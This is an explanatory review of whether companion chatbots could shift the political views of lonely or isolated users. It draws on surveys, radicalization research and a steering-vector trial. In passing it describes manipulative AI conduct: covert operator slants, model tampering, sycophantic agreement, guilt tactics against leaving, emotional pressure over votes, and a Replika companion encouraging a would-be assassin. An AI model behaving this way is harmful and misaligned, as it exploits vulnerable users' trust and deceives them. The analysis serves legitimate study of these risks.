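# Political influence of companion chatbots on socially isolated users

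## The worry stated as an argument

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. Replika, one of the best known, launched in 2017 and had more than 30 million users by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). Its users name their character, choose its looks and decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. The software keeps a memory of earlier conversations and answers at any hour.

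Many people who use companion chatbots are lonely, and some have hardly anyone else to talk to. The conversations are private, friendly and sometimes long, so users could form or change political opinions in them. The opinions of people with few other ties might shift most. This worry combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

### Companions and assistants

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot built for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some people also use one for company, so it is hard to separate these assistants from companion chatbots. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users at length. Some people used Replika as a writing aid, and some confided in ChatGPT. Users liked much the same things about both chatbots, including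 replies that felt personal, constant availability and unlimited tolerance.

The definition above counts a chatbot as a companion if it is either designed or used as one, so the maker's label is a poor guide to which chatbots qualify. ChatGPT is a companion for someone who keeps up a friendship with it and a tool for a colleague who only uses it to fix spreadsheets.

### Isolated, lonely or excluded

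Social isolation means having few social contacts or ties, which an observer could in principle count. A retired man who lives alone and speaks to two people a week is isolated, even if he likes it that way. Loneliness is the painful feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. A student with four flatmates can be lonely if she feels that none of them knows her. Social exclusion, or ostracism, happens when other people ignore or reject someone. A nurse whose colleagues stop asking her to lunch is excluded, though she may go home to a family she loves.

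One person can be all three, but a finding about the nurse may not hold for the surveyor. Much of the difficulty in the chapters ahead arises because people cite studies of one condition as evidence about another.

### How many people use AI for company

Published estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for companionship range from 4% to 27%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, based on a February 2026 survey, found that 4% use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey run at Elon University three months later, classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". That group included anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement,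 in the past six months.

The two surveys' results are closer than they look. In the Elon group, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had used it when feeling lonely and 9% for romantic chat. The group was 27% of adult internet users, so the 20% who used AI when lonely make up a little over 5% of all adult internet users, near Pew's 4%. On a looser question, 38% of the group, or about one internet user in ten, agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. These narrower figures are more useful than the 27% for a question about isolated people. The Elon survey also supports the point about labels, since 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a platform of invented characters.

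Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 7% of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. Some housebound pensioners do have AI friends, but they are not typical users.

The figures are far higher among young people. In a study that Gallup conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and published in November 2026, 33% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of the adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young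 people have an AI companion*, 2026).

In Gallup's study, young people who used AI companions reported more loneliness than other respondents. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Around 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at most 7% had none. Even if all of them used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who do. Most young companion users therefore have a close in-person friend, and although some are still lonely, few can be isolated in the strict sense.

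Loneliness is one reason people turn to these systems. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months, in which lonely people were more likely to seek company from chatbots. Discretion is another reason, as 39% of the Elon group had told AI things they would not tell other people. Still, when asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI.

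### Political influence and where it could come from

Political influence here means any change the chatbot causes in a person's political beliefs, attitudes, votes or actions, whether or not anyone intended it. This includes both a changed opinion about a bus levy and radicalization, which means coming to support, intend or commit political violence. Those are three separate outcomes, since most people who support violence never commit any. The influence could have four sources.

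The company that operates a companion can steer its model. It decides on any further training and writes standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally never see. Adding one sentence to those instructions could make the companion raise a ballot measure with every user in a state. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses another route, tampering, in which someone interferes with a model during development so that it covertly serves an objective. The fear is that one person or a small group could secretly influence a model that a great many people use. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that tampering would work in practice, and experts disagree about whether ordinary security would stop it.

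On platforms where people publish characters for others to talk to, a third party could release an affectionate girlfriend character that expresses firm views on immigration. The third party could be a campaign, a foreign government or a teenager, and could do this without the platform's owner knowing.

A model can also have a slant that nobody intended, picked up from its training data or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Such a slant pushes all users the same way, whatever they thought before. In the United States, those users would be politically mixed. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 33% of the companion users in the Elon survey are Democrats, 32% are Republicans and 29% are independents.

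Lastly, a chatbot can repeat the user's own views back to them. Developers attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The repetition counts as influence only if it changes the user, for instance if they become more certain, move further in the same direction or become readier to act.

### Reasons and pressure

Influence is not bad in itself. People change their minds after good conversations, and a lonely person has as much right to that as anyone. The usual distinction is between persuasion by reasons and manipulation. Persuasion offers relevant reasons that the listener can check and reject, while manipulation influences the listener by other means, such as guilt, fear or a false impression.

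A user might ask her companion chatbot whether the city should tax empty homes. It replies that the tax would bring flats onto the market and that another city raised money that way. This is legitimate persuasion, because she asked, the points concern the tax, and she can look them up. It would not be legitimate if the operator had secretly instructed the model to favour the tax and leave out the best objections. Each sentence might still be true, but she would mistake one-sided advocacy for a friend's honest opinion.

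A companion might tell its user that it would feel hurt if he voted for the other party. This has no bearing on which party would govern better, and it could sway him only because he cares about the companion. A human friend might say the same words and mean something relevant, for example that the other party plans to deport her. The companion has no such stake in the result, and there is no good evidence that it has feelings the vote could hurt, so its message is manipulation.

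A companion chatbot may influence even a user who knows what it is. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They argue that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent this.

Many cases fall between these two. A companion might spend months on what might be called relationship-seeking behaviour (claims of feeling, self-disclosure, signs of personal interest) and then give sound arguments for a tax. It is offering reasons, but its earlier behaviour has made the user more receptive to them. Bengio and colleagues list the difficulty of defining manipulation as an obstacle to monitoring for it, and expect that rules against it would also restrict useful educational and emotional applications. Surveying users does not settle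 much either. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of surveyed American users of AI language models said they had felt manipulated. That figure covers manipulation of any kind and leaves out manipulation that users did not notice, which is the most successful kind.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the worry can take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

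1. Isolation makes people more open to political change.
2. Isolated people are drawn to companion chatbots and attach to them more strongly than others do.
3. Attachment to a source makes that source more persuasive.
4. Political content reaches users in these conversations.

Therefore isolated users are more open to political influence from companions than other users are.

The attachment in premises 2 and 3 is parasocial, meaning that someone feels a bond with a figure or system that cannot return it as a person would. The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described such bonds between audiences and media figures in 1956. A chatbot, unlike those figures, replies to each user individually, which makes it easier to forget that the bond is one-sided.

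Two separate routes lead to the conclusion. The first needs only premise 1 and is not specific to chatbots. If isolation loosens political views in general, an isolated person will be easier to sway whether the source is a leaflet, television, a recruiter or a companion chatbot, so research from long before chatbots bears directly on this route. The second route needs both premises 2 and 3. If isolated people attach more strongly to companions but attachment adds nothing to persuasion, their attachment has no political effect. If attachment does persuade but sociable users attach just as strongly, everyone is at risk and isolated users are not a special case. A critic who wants to block the conclusion therefore has to defeat premise 1 and at least one of premises 2 and 3.

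The critic can instead challenge premise 4, because both routes depend on it. The companion's total influence on a user over a year is roughly *n* × *s*, where *n* is the number of political exchanges they have in that year (exposure) and *s* is the average distance each one moves the user's views (susceptibility). If *n* is zero, the companion has no influence through these exchanges, however susceptible the user is.

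The argument also has a gap, because premise 4 is only that political content reaches users, not that it reaches isolated users as often as others. If an isolated user's views shift one and a half times as far per political conversation as another user's, but she has half as many of those conversations, her total shift over a year is three quarters of the other user's. The conclusion then holds for each conversation but not for the year.

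Survey figures on exposure are modest so far. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults had used chatbots to get information about the election. In the Elon group, 11% had used AI to explore whom or what to vote for, and 41% had used it to understand the news. These people may not have done so in the same conversations where they looked for company.

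Susceptibility is how far a person's views move in response to a given message, not which views the person already holds. A survey that finds more extreme opinions among lonely people has not shown that they are easier to persuade, because it would find the same thing if they held extreme views and rarely changed them. To test the conclusion, a researcher has to give the same message to isolated people and to others and compare how far their views shift. In statistical terms, the conclusion requires isolation to be a *moderator*, a trait that changes the size of an effect.

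Finally, the conclusion compares isolated users with other users but doesn't specify how large the influence is, so the argument could be sound even if the danger is small. Researchers often measure influence in standard deviations, a unit of spread that lets them compare studies with different scales. When scores are bell-shaped, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If a conversation moves most users by 0.02 standard deviations and isolated users by 0.04, isolated users are twice as susceptible, but hardly anyone's vote changes.

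### A companion that only agrees

Another worry is that a companion could do harm even if nobody is using it to persuade. Suppose it has no slant, sponsor or political instructions, and simply agrees with whatever its user believes. Someone with many friends will sooner or later hear one of them object, but an isolated user may have nobody who disagrees. The harm would come as much from that lack of disagreement as from the companion's replies.

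Agreement of this kind is hard to separate from what makes a companion pleasant. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models, each since superseded, with 368 messages modelled on how people describe their AI companions on Reddit, such as telling the chatbot that it is the only one who understands. It sorted the replies by whether they strengthened the bond or kept a boundary, and it lists sycophancy among the behaviours that strengthen the bond. Bond-strengthening behaviour was much more common in all four models. In the Elon group, 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

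Here the user brings up the politics, so exposure doesn't depend on the chatbot raising it. The content can be anything from a complaint about parking to the plan of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose Replika companion encouraged him before he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen. The expected effect also differs from persuasion, which moves people towards a message and can be measured by comparing their views before and after. An agreeable companion would leave its user on the same side but more certain, so a study that counts only people who change sides would record no influence.

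## Loneliness, isolation and openness to political change

The first premise, that isolation makes people more open to political change, is much older than chatbots. Its best-known version is in "Ideology and Terror" (1953) by Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany. The essay later became a chapter of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. Arendt argued that loneliness prepares people for totalitarian rule. She wrote that loneliness had once mostly affected people in marginal situations, such as old age, but had become an everyday experience for masses of people in the twentieth century.

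Arendt reasoned that people trust what they see and think partly because others confirm it. Someone who has lost the company of others begins to doubt their own experience. They can still reason, because deduction doesn't require other people. An ideology gives them a single premise, for example that all history is a struggle between races, and they can derive everything else from it without checking it against experience or other people's views.

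Hannah Arendt distinguished isolation from loneliness. By isolation she meant being unable to act together with others politically, as under a tyrant who bans meetings, so people with a warm family at home could still be isolated. By loneliness she meant the feeling of belonging nowhere in the world. Her claim that loneliness prepares people for totalitarian rule also concerned whole societies, so a survey that compares lonely people with their less lonely neighbours tests only part of it.

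Later sociologists of "mass society" turned ideas like hers into predictions about individuals. Langenkamp and Bienstman (2022), in *Populism and Layers of Social Belonging*, describe two. The first is that people who lose their social networks may drop out of politics, because they lose things that help them take part, such as information and friends who expect them to vote. The second is that they may turn to a party or movement for the sense of community they have lost. Only the second would support premise 1, because dropping out of politics is different from becoming easier to persuade.

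### Conspiracy beliefs

A conspiracist worldview, the general belief that powerful people secretly direct events, resembles what Arendt described, because it also explains a great deal from one premise. In *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife*, Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues (2024) studied this worldview with a survey that followed 2,215 Norwegians. Participants reported their loneliness five times between 1992, when they were about 15, and 2020, when they were about 43. In 2020 they also answered questions about conspiracies.

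The researchers used the five reports to estimate how lonely each person was at the start and how fast their loneliness rose afterwards. Both predicted a conspiracist worldview in midlife, with standardized coefficients of 0.11 for the starting level and 0.17 for the rise. This means that a person whose loneliness rose one standard deviation faster than average scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on conspiracism, or at about the 57th percentile instead of the 50th if scores follow a bell curve. When the researchers adjusted for symptoms of depression and anxiety, the coefficient for the rise fell to 0.11 and the one for the starting level stayed at 0.11.

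The survey measured conspiracism only once, so nobody knows what the participants believed at 15. Some may have put off classmates with talk of secret plots and become lonely as a result. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues call the single measurement a major limitation.

They also suggest three ways loneliness could lead to conspiracy beliefs. Someone without friends may find it less hurtful to blame a plot by malicious people than their own failings. Lonely people might also join conspiracist groups for the company, although other research linking loneliness to withdrawal counts against this. Finally, a lonely person may have nobody to object when they start to form an odd idea, which is why people worry about a companion chatbot that only agrees.

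Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025), in *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, used repeated measures of both loneliness and conspiracy belief from two panels. The German panel had 1,604 people and three waves between December 2020 and July 2021. The Austrian panel had 1,502 people and five waves between May 2020 and March 2022. The German participants answered questions about conspiracies in general, while the Austrians rated four claims about COVID-19, including one that 5G transmitters were responsible for the virus.

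By surveying the same people repeatedly, researchers can separate differences between people from changes within a person. Suppose Karin is usually lonelier than Jonas and also believes more conspiracy theories. This is a between-person difference, which shows who holds such beliefs. Now suppose Karin loses touch with a friend and feels lonelier than she normally does. If by the next survey she also believes more conspiracy theories than she normally does, that is a within-person effect, which shows how someone's beliefs change after their life changes. The difference between Karin and Jonas can exist without any within-person effect, perhaps because Karin has always been mistrustful, and her mistrust has both driven friends away and made conspiracy theories seem plausible.

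Premise 1 is about how isolation affects a person, so it needs within-person evidence. In both panels, lonelier people believed more, with between-person correlations of 0.22 in Germany and 0.25 in Austria. But neither loneliness nor belief predicted later levels of the other. The standardized effects of loneliness on belief at the next wave were between −0.05 and 0.04, and none differed reliably from zero.

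This null result has limits. Both panels ran during the pandemic, when lockdowns were changing many people's social lives. The samples were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could easily have missed small ones. Bertlich and colleagues cite a New Zealand study of more than 55,000 people that found small effects over time between psychological needs and conspiracy beliefs. In the German panel, the most conspiracy-minded participants were more likely to drop out.

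The paper suggests that passing loneliness may be harmless and that only loneliness lasting for years leads people to blame others. That would fit the Norwegian results, and a panel of under two years could not rule it out. But the Norwegian survey doesn't confirm it, because it tracked changes in loneliness and compared people's beliefs only at a single date, so it could not show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

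Bertlich and colleagues note that a third factor could also produce the correlation, such as mild paranoia or low socioeconomic status, both of which are associated with loneliness and conspiracy belief. There is also evidence that conspiracy belief can lead to loneliness. In studies they review, people with a friend or relative who had taken up QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, said the relationship had got worse since.

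Experiments could settle which way the causation runs, because the researcher decides who is made to feel lonely. Bertlich and colleagues describe one by Jolley and colleagues, who randomly assigned some participants to remember a time when they were lonely. These participants felt lonelier afterwards, but they believed in conspiracy theories no more than the control group did. Jolley and colleagues point out that remembering loneliness for a few minutes is a weak substitute for being lonely for years, so the result is only modest evidence against loneliness causing conspiracy belief.

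Poon and colleagues, also covered in the review, found that making participants feel ostracized increased their endorsement of conspiracy theories. The two results are compatible. A man whose colleagues have stopped speaking to him has people to blame, and he may find a theory about hidden enemies more plausible than a lonely widower whom nobody has wronged would. If that explains the difference, the ostracism finding is weak evidence about people who merely lack company.

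### Voting

*Loneliness is positively associated with populist radical right support* (2025) covers nine European countries, with its strongest evidence from the Netherlands. In all 15 tests on Dutch data from 2008 to 2023, lonelier people were more likely to support the populist radical right. Eleven of the results were statistically significant, with odds ratios from 1.1 to 1.38. If 10% of a less lonely group supported such a party, those ratios would mean about 11% to 13% support in a lonelier group.

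Among the other eight countries, only Denmark's result was statistically significant. The samples in these countries were too small to detect effects of this size reliably, so the nonsignificant results are little evidence against the Dutch finding, but they also don't show that it holds elsewhere.

"Lonely" may be too broad a category here. Researchers distinguish social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle such as friends and colleagues, from emotional loneliness, the lack of a close bond such as a partner. Berlingieri, d'Hombres and Kovacic (2025), in *Disentangling loneliness and trust in populist voting behaviour in Europe*, examined both among more than 25,000 people in the 27 European Union countries. Social loneliness was associated with voting for populist parties, particularly on the extreme right, while emotional loneliness was associated with further-left, non-populist preferences.

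They also had participants play a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to hand to someone who may return some of it. This let them separate loneliness from mistrust, which often accompanies it. Participants who trusted more supported right-wing populists less, but loneliness was associated with that support independently of trust.

These results do not clearly support the worry about companion chatbots. A chatbot that acts as a partner or confidant offers the kind of bond that emotionally lonely people lack, but Berlingieri and colleagues link populism to a different kind of loneliness. They also found that loneliness mattered more for women and older people, and few older people use chatbots for company. Chatbots could still influence the people who do use them, but those users may not resemble the lonely voters in these studies.

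These studies measured loneliness, while Langenkamp and Bienstman come closer to measuring isolation. They analysed four waves of the European Social Survey, from 2012 to 2018, with about 100,000 respondents in 25 countries. Respondents reported how often they met friends, relatives or colleagues, how many people they could discuss intimate matters with, and whether they were more or less socially active than others their age. They also reported their membership of organisations and religious communities.

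On every measure, poor social connection was more strongly associated with not voting than with voting for a populist party. People who rated themselves least socially active were nearly 10 percentage points less likely to vote than those who rated themselves most active. Among voters, the least active were about 2 points more likely to choose a populist party over a mainstream one.

All the measures of weak belonging predicted votes for right-wing populists, but only infrequent contact and the lack of group membership predicted votes for left-wing ones. Langenkamp and Bienstman argue that loneliness makes people anxious and eager for security, and that right-wing populists appeal to them by promising a united people and a return to a safer past. In their view, left-wing populists are less reassuring because they propose to transform society.

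If they are right, loneliness makes one kind of message more attractive but does not make people open to political change in general. A lonely person might be harder than average to win over to a programme of radical reform. Their data cannot confirm this, because each respondent answered only once and nobody recorded which messages the respondents had heard.

In *The Lonely Citizen Vs. The Isolated Citizen*, Marolla proposes a study that would go further by following the same people over time in a Dutch panel and measuring isolation and loneliness separately. Marolla expects isolated people to withdraw from politics and lonely people to move towards the radical right. People whose isolation and loneliness don't match, such as those who have plenty of contacts but still feel lonely, are expected to be especially likely to switch parties. Switching parties is more relevant to premise 1 than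 leaning right, since a person can lean right all their life without anyone having persuaded them. The study has no results yet, so these are still hypotheses.

### Attitudes, intentions and acts

Radicalization is the outcome people fear most. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) combined 127 studies from democratic countries and reported separate results for attitudes, intentions and acts. They note that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them violently. A factor that predicts radical beliefs may therefore be a poor predictor of violent acts.

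The review gives each factor a pooled correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means two things are unrelated. The factors closest to isolation come first, followed by two others for comparison.

| Factor | Radical attitudes | Radical intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Few social contacts or activities | 0.16 | Not pooled |
| Feeling that one has enough support from others | −0.12 | Not pooled |
| Social alienation ("anomia") | 0.19 | 0.25 |
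| Weak attachment to society | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Connectedness to one's own group | Not pooled | 0.23 |
| Excuses for wrongdoing ("moral neutralization") | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The correlation of 0.16 for few contacts is the best available figure for isolation in the strict sense. Squaring it shows that the two measures share less than 3% of their variation. The estimate comes from only seven results and 2,168 people, in a review with more than 350,000 participants. For radical behaviour, weak attachment to society had a pooled correlation of 0.11, from only two results.

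People with strong ties to their own group, however, were more willing to use violence for it, and so, to a lesser degree, were extraverts. Having friends mostly of one's own background correlated with radical attitudes at 0.31, about twice the figure for having few contacts. The typical radical in these data has social contacts, though perhaps within a narrow circle.

Of the review's 206 samples, 186 were cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned people at a single point in time. Wolfowicz and colleagues therefore warn against inferring causation from the correlations. A young man may drift into a violent movement because he has lost his friends, but they may also have left because of what he had started saying about violence.

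Results can also depend on which part of an extremist outlook a study measures. Vukčević Marković, Nicović and Živanović (2021), in *Contextual and Psychological Predictors of Militant Extremist Mindset in Youth*, surveyed 271 Serbian secondary-school students. Lonelier students were more accepting of violence, but loneliness did not predict whether students saw the world as wicked and badly wrong, or whether they justified violence on religious grounds. On Arendt's account, lonely people should be drawn to such sweeping beliefs, so this small study gives it little support.

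*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared the 12 factors with the strongest correlations in the review, using surveys of 10,407 people in 40 countries. Neither isolation nor loneliness was among the 12, so the study did not test them. After the researchers accounted for the overlap between factors, moral neutralization, an obsessive passion for a cause and a sense of discrimination had the strongest associations with radical intentions. A sense of discrimination is the closest of these to social exclusion, but it concerns the treatment of one's group, so a person with many friends in that group can still feel it strongly.

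### The quest for significance

The significance-quest theory of the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues is an influential explanation of why someone who feels shut out might come to support violence. It is also known as the 3N model, after its three parts: need, narrative and network. The need is to matter and to have the respect of people one cares about. Humiliation, failure or rejection can take away this sense of significance, and the person then looks for a way to get it back. The narrative is an ideology that presents violence against a particular enemy as a route to honour. The network is a group of people who share and affirm the narrative and treat those who fight as heroes.

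In this model, loneliness has no political effect by itself. A rejected person could restore a sense of mattering by joining a choir or coaching a football team. The need to matter becomes dangerous when the person encounters a violent narrative and other people reward them for accepting it. The model therefore supports only a conditional version of premise 1, in which the effect of isolation depends on who reaches the isolated person first.

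*Radicalization Leading to Violence* (Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues, 2019) tested the model with surveys in Canada, Pakistan and Spain. People who felt more alienated from society supported political violence more, with correlations of 0.59, 0.31 and 0.25. Those who supported violence were more likely to want to join a radical group or to know people who approved of violence.

The Canadian correlation is far higher than any in the table, partly because of the items in the alienation scale. They include "I refuse to be part of Canadian society" and statements about fitting in with Canadian values. Agreeing with the first is a political stance, so its link with support for political violence is unsurprising. A pensioner who loves Canada but sees nobody all week would score low on most of the scale.

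The same paper reports an experiment with 319 Americans. Some wrote about a time when they distanced themselves from the average American and did not identify with the country's culture and values. The others wrote about a long toothache. Support for political violence averaged 2.47 on a six-point scale in the alienation group and 2.21 in the toothache group. The difference was borderline statistically significant and accounted for about 1% of the variation in support.

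This is weak evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges in its call for a replication. The task also involved dwelling on what participants disliked about their country, which could raise sympathy for political violence without making anyone feel alone. A task about missing one's friends would have been a better test of isolation.

Experiments on social exclusion have found clearer effects. *Regaining power* (Pfundmair and Mahr, 2022) summarises earlier work in which excluded participants were more willing to support extreme organisations and even to commit violence for a radical group. One of those studies traced this to a lost sense of control. Pfundmair and Mahr looked for the same link outside the laboratory, among 171 German and Austrian critics of COVID-19 restrictions. Those who felt more excluded by the rules were somewhat more willing to break the law to fight them, with a correlation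 of 0.17 that held for people on the left and on the right. But average willingness was low, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people who already wanted to fight the rules may have been more likely to describe themselves as excluded.

Knapton, Renström and Lindén (2022), in *The abortion divide*, recruited more than 500 people from US states where most residents oppose abortion and from states where most support it, so that some participants agreed with most people in their state and some did not. Each participant read about a fictional activist group on their own side. Participants whose view was in the minority in their state felt more excluded. On both sides of the issue, they were also more willing to take radical action for the group, such as vandalizing buildings.

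The study was not a true experiment, because people choose where to live and may differ in other ways from state to state. Knapton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers excluded people because of their opinion on Brexit. Those people then identified more strongly with the European Union and became more willing to join and act for a pro-EU group.

In both studies, exclusion made people more committed to the side they were already on and did not lead them to change sides. Greater commitment is a political change, though most people who worry about a stranger influencing a lonely person are thinking of conversion. An excluded supporter of abortion rights may be easier to recruit for a courthouse sit-in but no easier to convert to the opposite view. If the same holds for users of companion chatbots, a chatbot that encourages their existing views would be more of a concern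 than one that argues against them.

### Isolation before and after radicalization

If isolation drives people towards violence, it should come before their radicalization. In *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings*, Schuurman and Carthy (2023) compared 103 extremists who had planned or committed terrorist attacks with 103 who had not. Half were jihadists and half right-wing extremists, nearly all from Europe and North America. The researchers reconstructed each person's life before and during radicalization from interviews, autobiographies, police files and published accounts.

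Before radicalization, the people who later turned to terrorist violence were about as isolated as the comparison group, with a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations. During radicalization they were more isolated, by 0.87 standard deviations according to the paper. That figure should be treated with caution because the averages printed beside it imply a gap nearer 0.6, and a note on the scale, if correct, would mean that the violent group was less isolated, contrary to the paper's text.

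Other details in the same data support the authors' description. About 28% of each group had a partner before radicalization. During radicalization, 45% of the violent group had one, compared with 63% of the non-violent group. Most extremists in both groups also had some contact with people who saw things differently. Of those who did, 86% of the violent group and 50% of the non-violent group reduced or ended that contact as they radicalized.

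Schuurman and Carthy conclude that hardships such as isolation may matter mainly once a person has an ideology to interpret them with. A man who loses his job may first blame bad luck and later blame a corrupt system. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which people preparing for violence pull away from anyone who might talk them out of it. On either account, isolation would be part of radicalization but need not have been present at the start.

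However, both groups consisted of extremists, so the study cannot show whether isolation helps turn ordinary people into extremists. If isolation doubled everyone's chance of becoming an extremist but did not affect which extremists became violent, both groups would have been unusually isolated beforehand, and the study would still have found no difference between them. Detecting such an effect would require comparing extremists with the general public.

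### Holding a view and being easy to persuade

Even if all the correlations above were causal, they would not establish premise 1, because they concern the views that lonely people hold and not their susceptibility. A simple equation shows the difference:

*y* = *a* + *bM* + *cL* + *d*(*M* × *L*)

Here *y* is a person's view on some scale, *M* is 1 if they received a message and 0 if not, and *L* is their loneliness score. The number *a* is the view of a person with a loneliness score of zero who received no message, *b* is how far the message moves that person, and *c* is how much views differ with loneliness among people who received no message. Only *d* measures whether the message moves lonely people further than others. The surveys described above estimate something like *c*, while premise 1 is a claim about *d*.

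Lonely people can support a policy more strongly than others do and still be less influenced by a message in its favour. Suppose researchers measure support for closing a border on a scale from 0 to 100. Without any message, lonely people average 60 and others 50. After reading an article in favour of closure, lonely people average 62 and others 55. The article raised support by 2 points among lonely people and by 5 points among others.

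If lonely people believe in more conspiracies, this could be because they have been more easily persuaded over time, or because they have seen more messages promoting conspiracies. Someone with few friends may spend more evenings watching videos about conspiracies and end up believing more, even if each video affects them no more than it would anyone else. They may also have sought out the videos because they were already suspicious.

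The exclusion experiments come closest to measuring susceptibility. Knapton and colleagues cite several in which excluded people were more receptive to joining political groups. But if every participant in such an experiment reads the group's appeal, the result could mean either that the appeal had a greater effect on excluded people or that exclusion had made them keen to join something before they read it.

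To separate these explanations, a researcher would need four groups: excluded people who read the appeal, excluded people who did not, and the same two groups among people who had not been excluded. The appeal's effect on excluded people is the difference between the first two groups, its effect on the others is the difference between the last two, and *d* is the gap between these effects. None of the studies above makes that comparison for loneliness or isolation, and it requires many more participants than comparing two groups.

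Theory does not firmly predict whether socially isolated people are easier to sway. Excluded people want to belong again, and in studies that Knapton and colleagues review, they complied more with a group and tried harder at its tasks, which suggests they would be easier to sway. But Bertlich and colleagues note that prolonged loneliness is also associated with lower trust and a tendency to see bad intentions in others, which should make people harder to sway.

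Lonely people could be both resistant and open to political persuasion, depending on who is speaking. A lonely man might throw away a party's leaflet because he assumes the party is lying, then support the same policy when someone who has been kind to him recommends it. In an experiment that used only leaflets, he would appear hard to persuade, and researchers would miss the kind of influence that people fear from companion chatbots.

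## Who becomes attached to a companion chatbot

A chatbot can have a friend's influence only over people who come to care about it. Premise 2 claims that isolated people are drawn to companion chatbots and that they become more strongly attached to them than other users do. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an isolated man might use a companion app every evening to pass the time without becoming attached to it.

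### How a bond forms

Friendships grow partly through responsiveness, the sense that the other person understands and cares about what one says. A chatbot can produce this sense by replying to the details of what a user tells it. If a user mentions that her sister has cancelled another visit, it can ask whether she is angry or relieved, which many people would not do.

The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor argued in 1973 that people become close by gradually telling each other more personal things. A chatbot can respond to a confession by sharing a made-up fear of its own. Users find it easy to confide in a chatbot because they don't expect it to judge them or tell others.

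Memory and constant availability let the bond develop over time. A chatbot with a memory can ask on Thursday how Tuesday's job interview went, and users can write to it at three in the morning without feeling guilty. Some makers also discourage users from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, in which five responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These tactics kept people talking longer, though someone who stays out of guilt is not necessarily attached.

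The classic idea of a parasocial relationship only partly describes this bond. The bond is one-sided, like a viewer's attachment to a television presenter, but a chatbot's user can also ask for advice, object to it and get a different answer.

Research on television audiences is therefore a poor guide to how strong these bonds can become and to some of the forms they take. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, cite work in which Replika users saw their chatbot as a partner with emotional needs and felt obligations towards it, which few viewers feel towards a newsreader.

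### Turning warmth up and down

People who choose a warm chatbot may already differ from people who choose a businesslike one, so a survey of users can't show that warmth causes attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by randomly assigning people to warmer or colder versions of a chatbot. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

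Everyone talked to the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, which is far weaker than today's best systems. The researchers changed how much relationship-seeking behaviour it showed by intervening in its internal calculations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. At one of the middle layers, the researchers added another list of numbers, called a steering vector:

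*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's own list at that layer, *v* is the steering vector, and *λ* sets how much of the vector to add. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive *λ* makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative one makes it more formal and distant.

To find *v*, the researchers collected thousands of examples of a message with two possible replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. Each participant in the trial got one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

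The experiment used steering rather than a written instruction such as "be warm", which would have been simpler, because users can persuade a model to drop an instruction. When simulated users asked instructed models to act less like a friend, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The same kind of request changed the scores of strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. A participant who persuaded a warm chatbot to be cold would no longer have been in the condition they were randomly assigned to.

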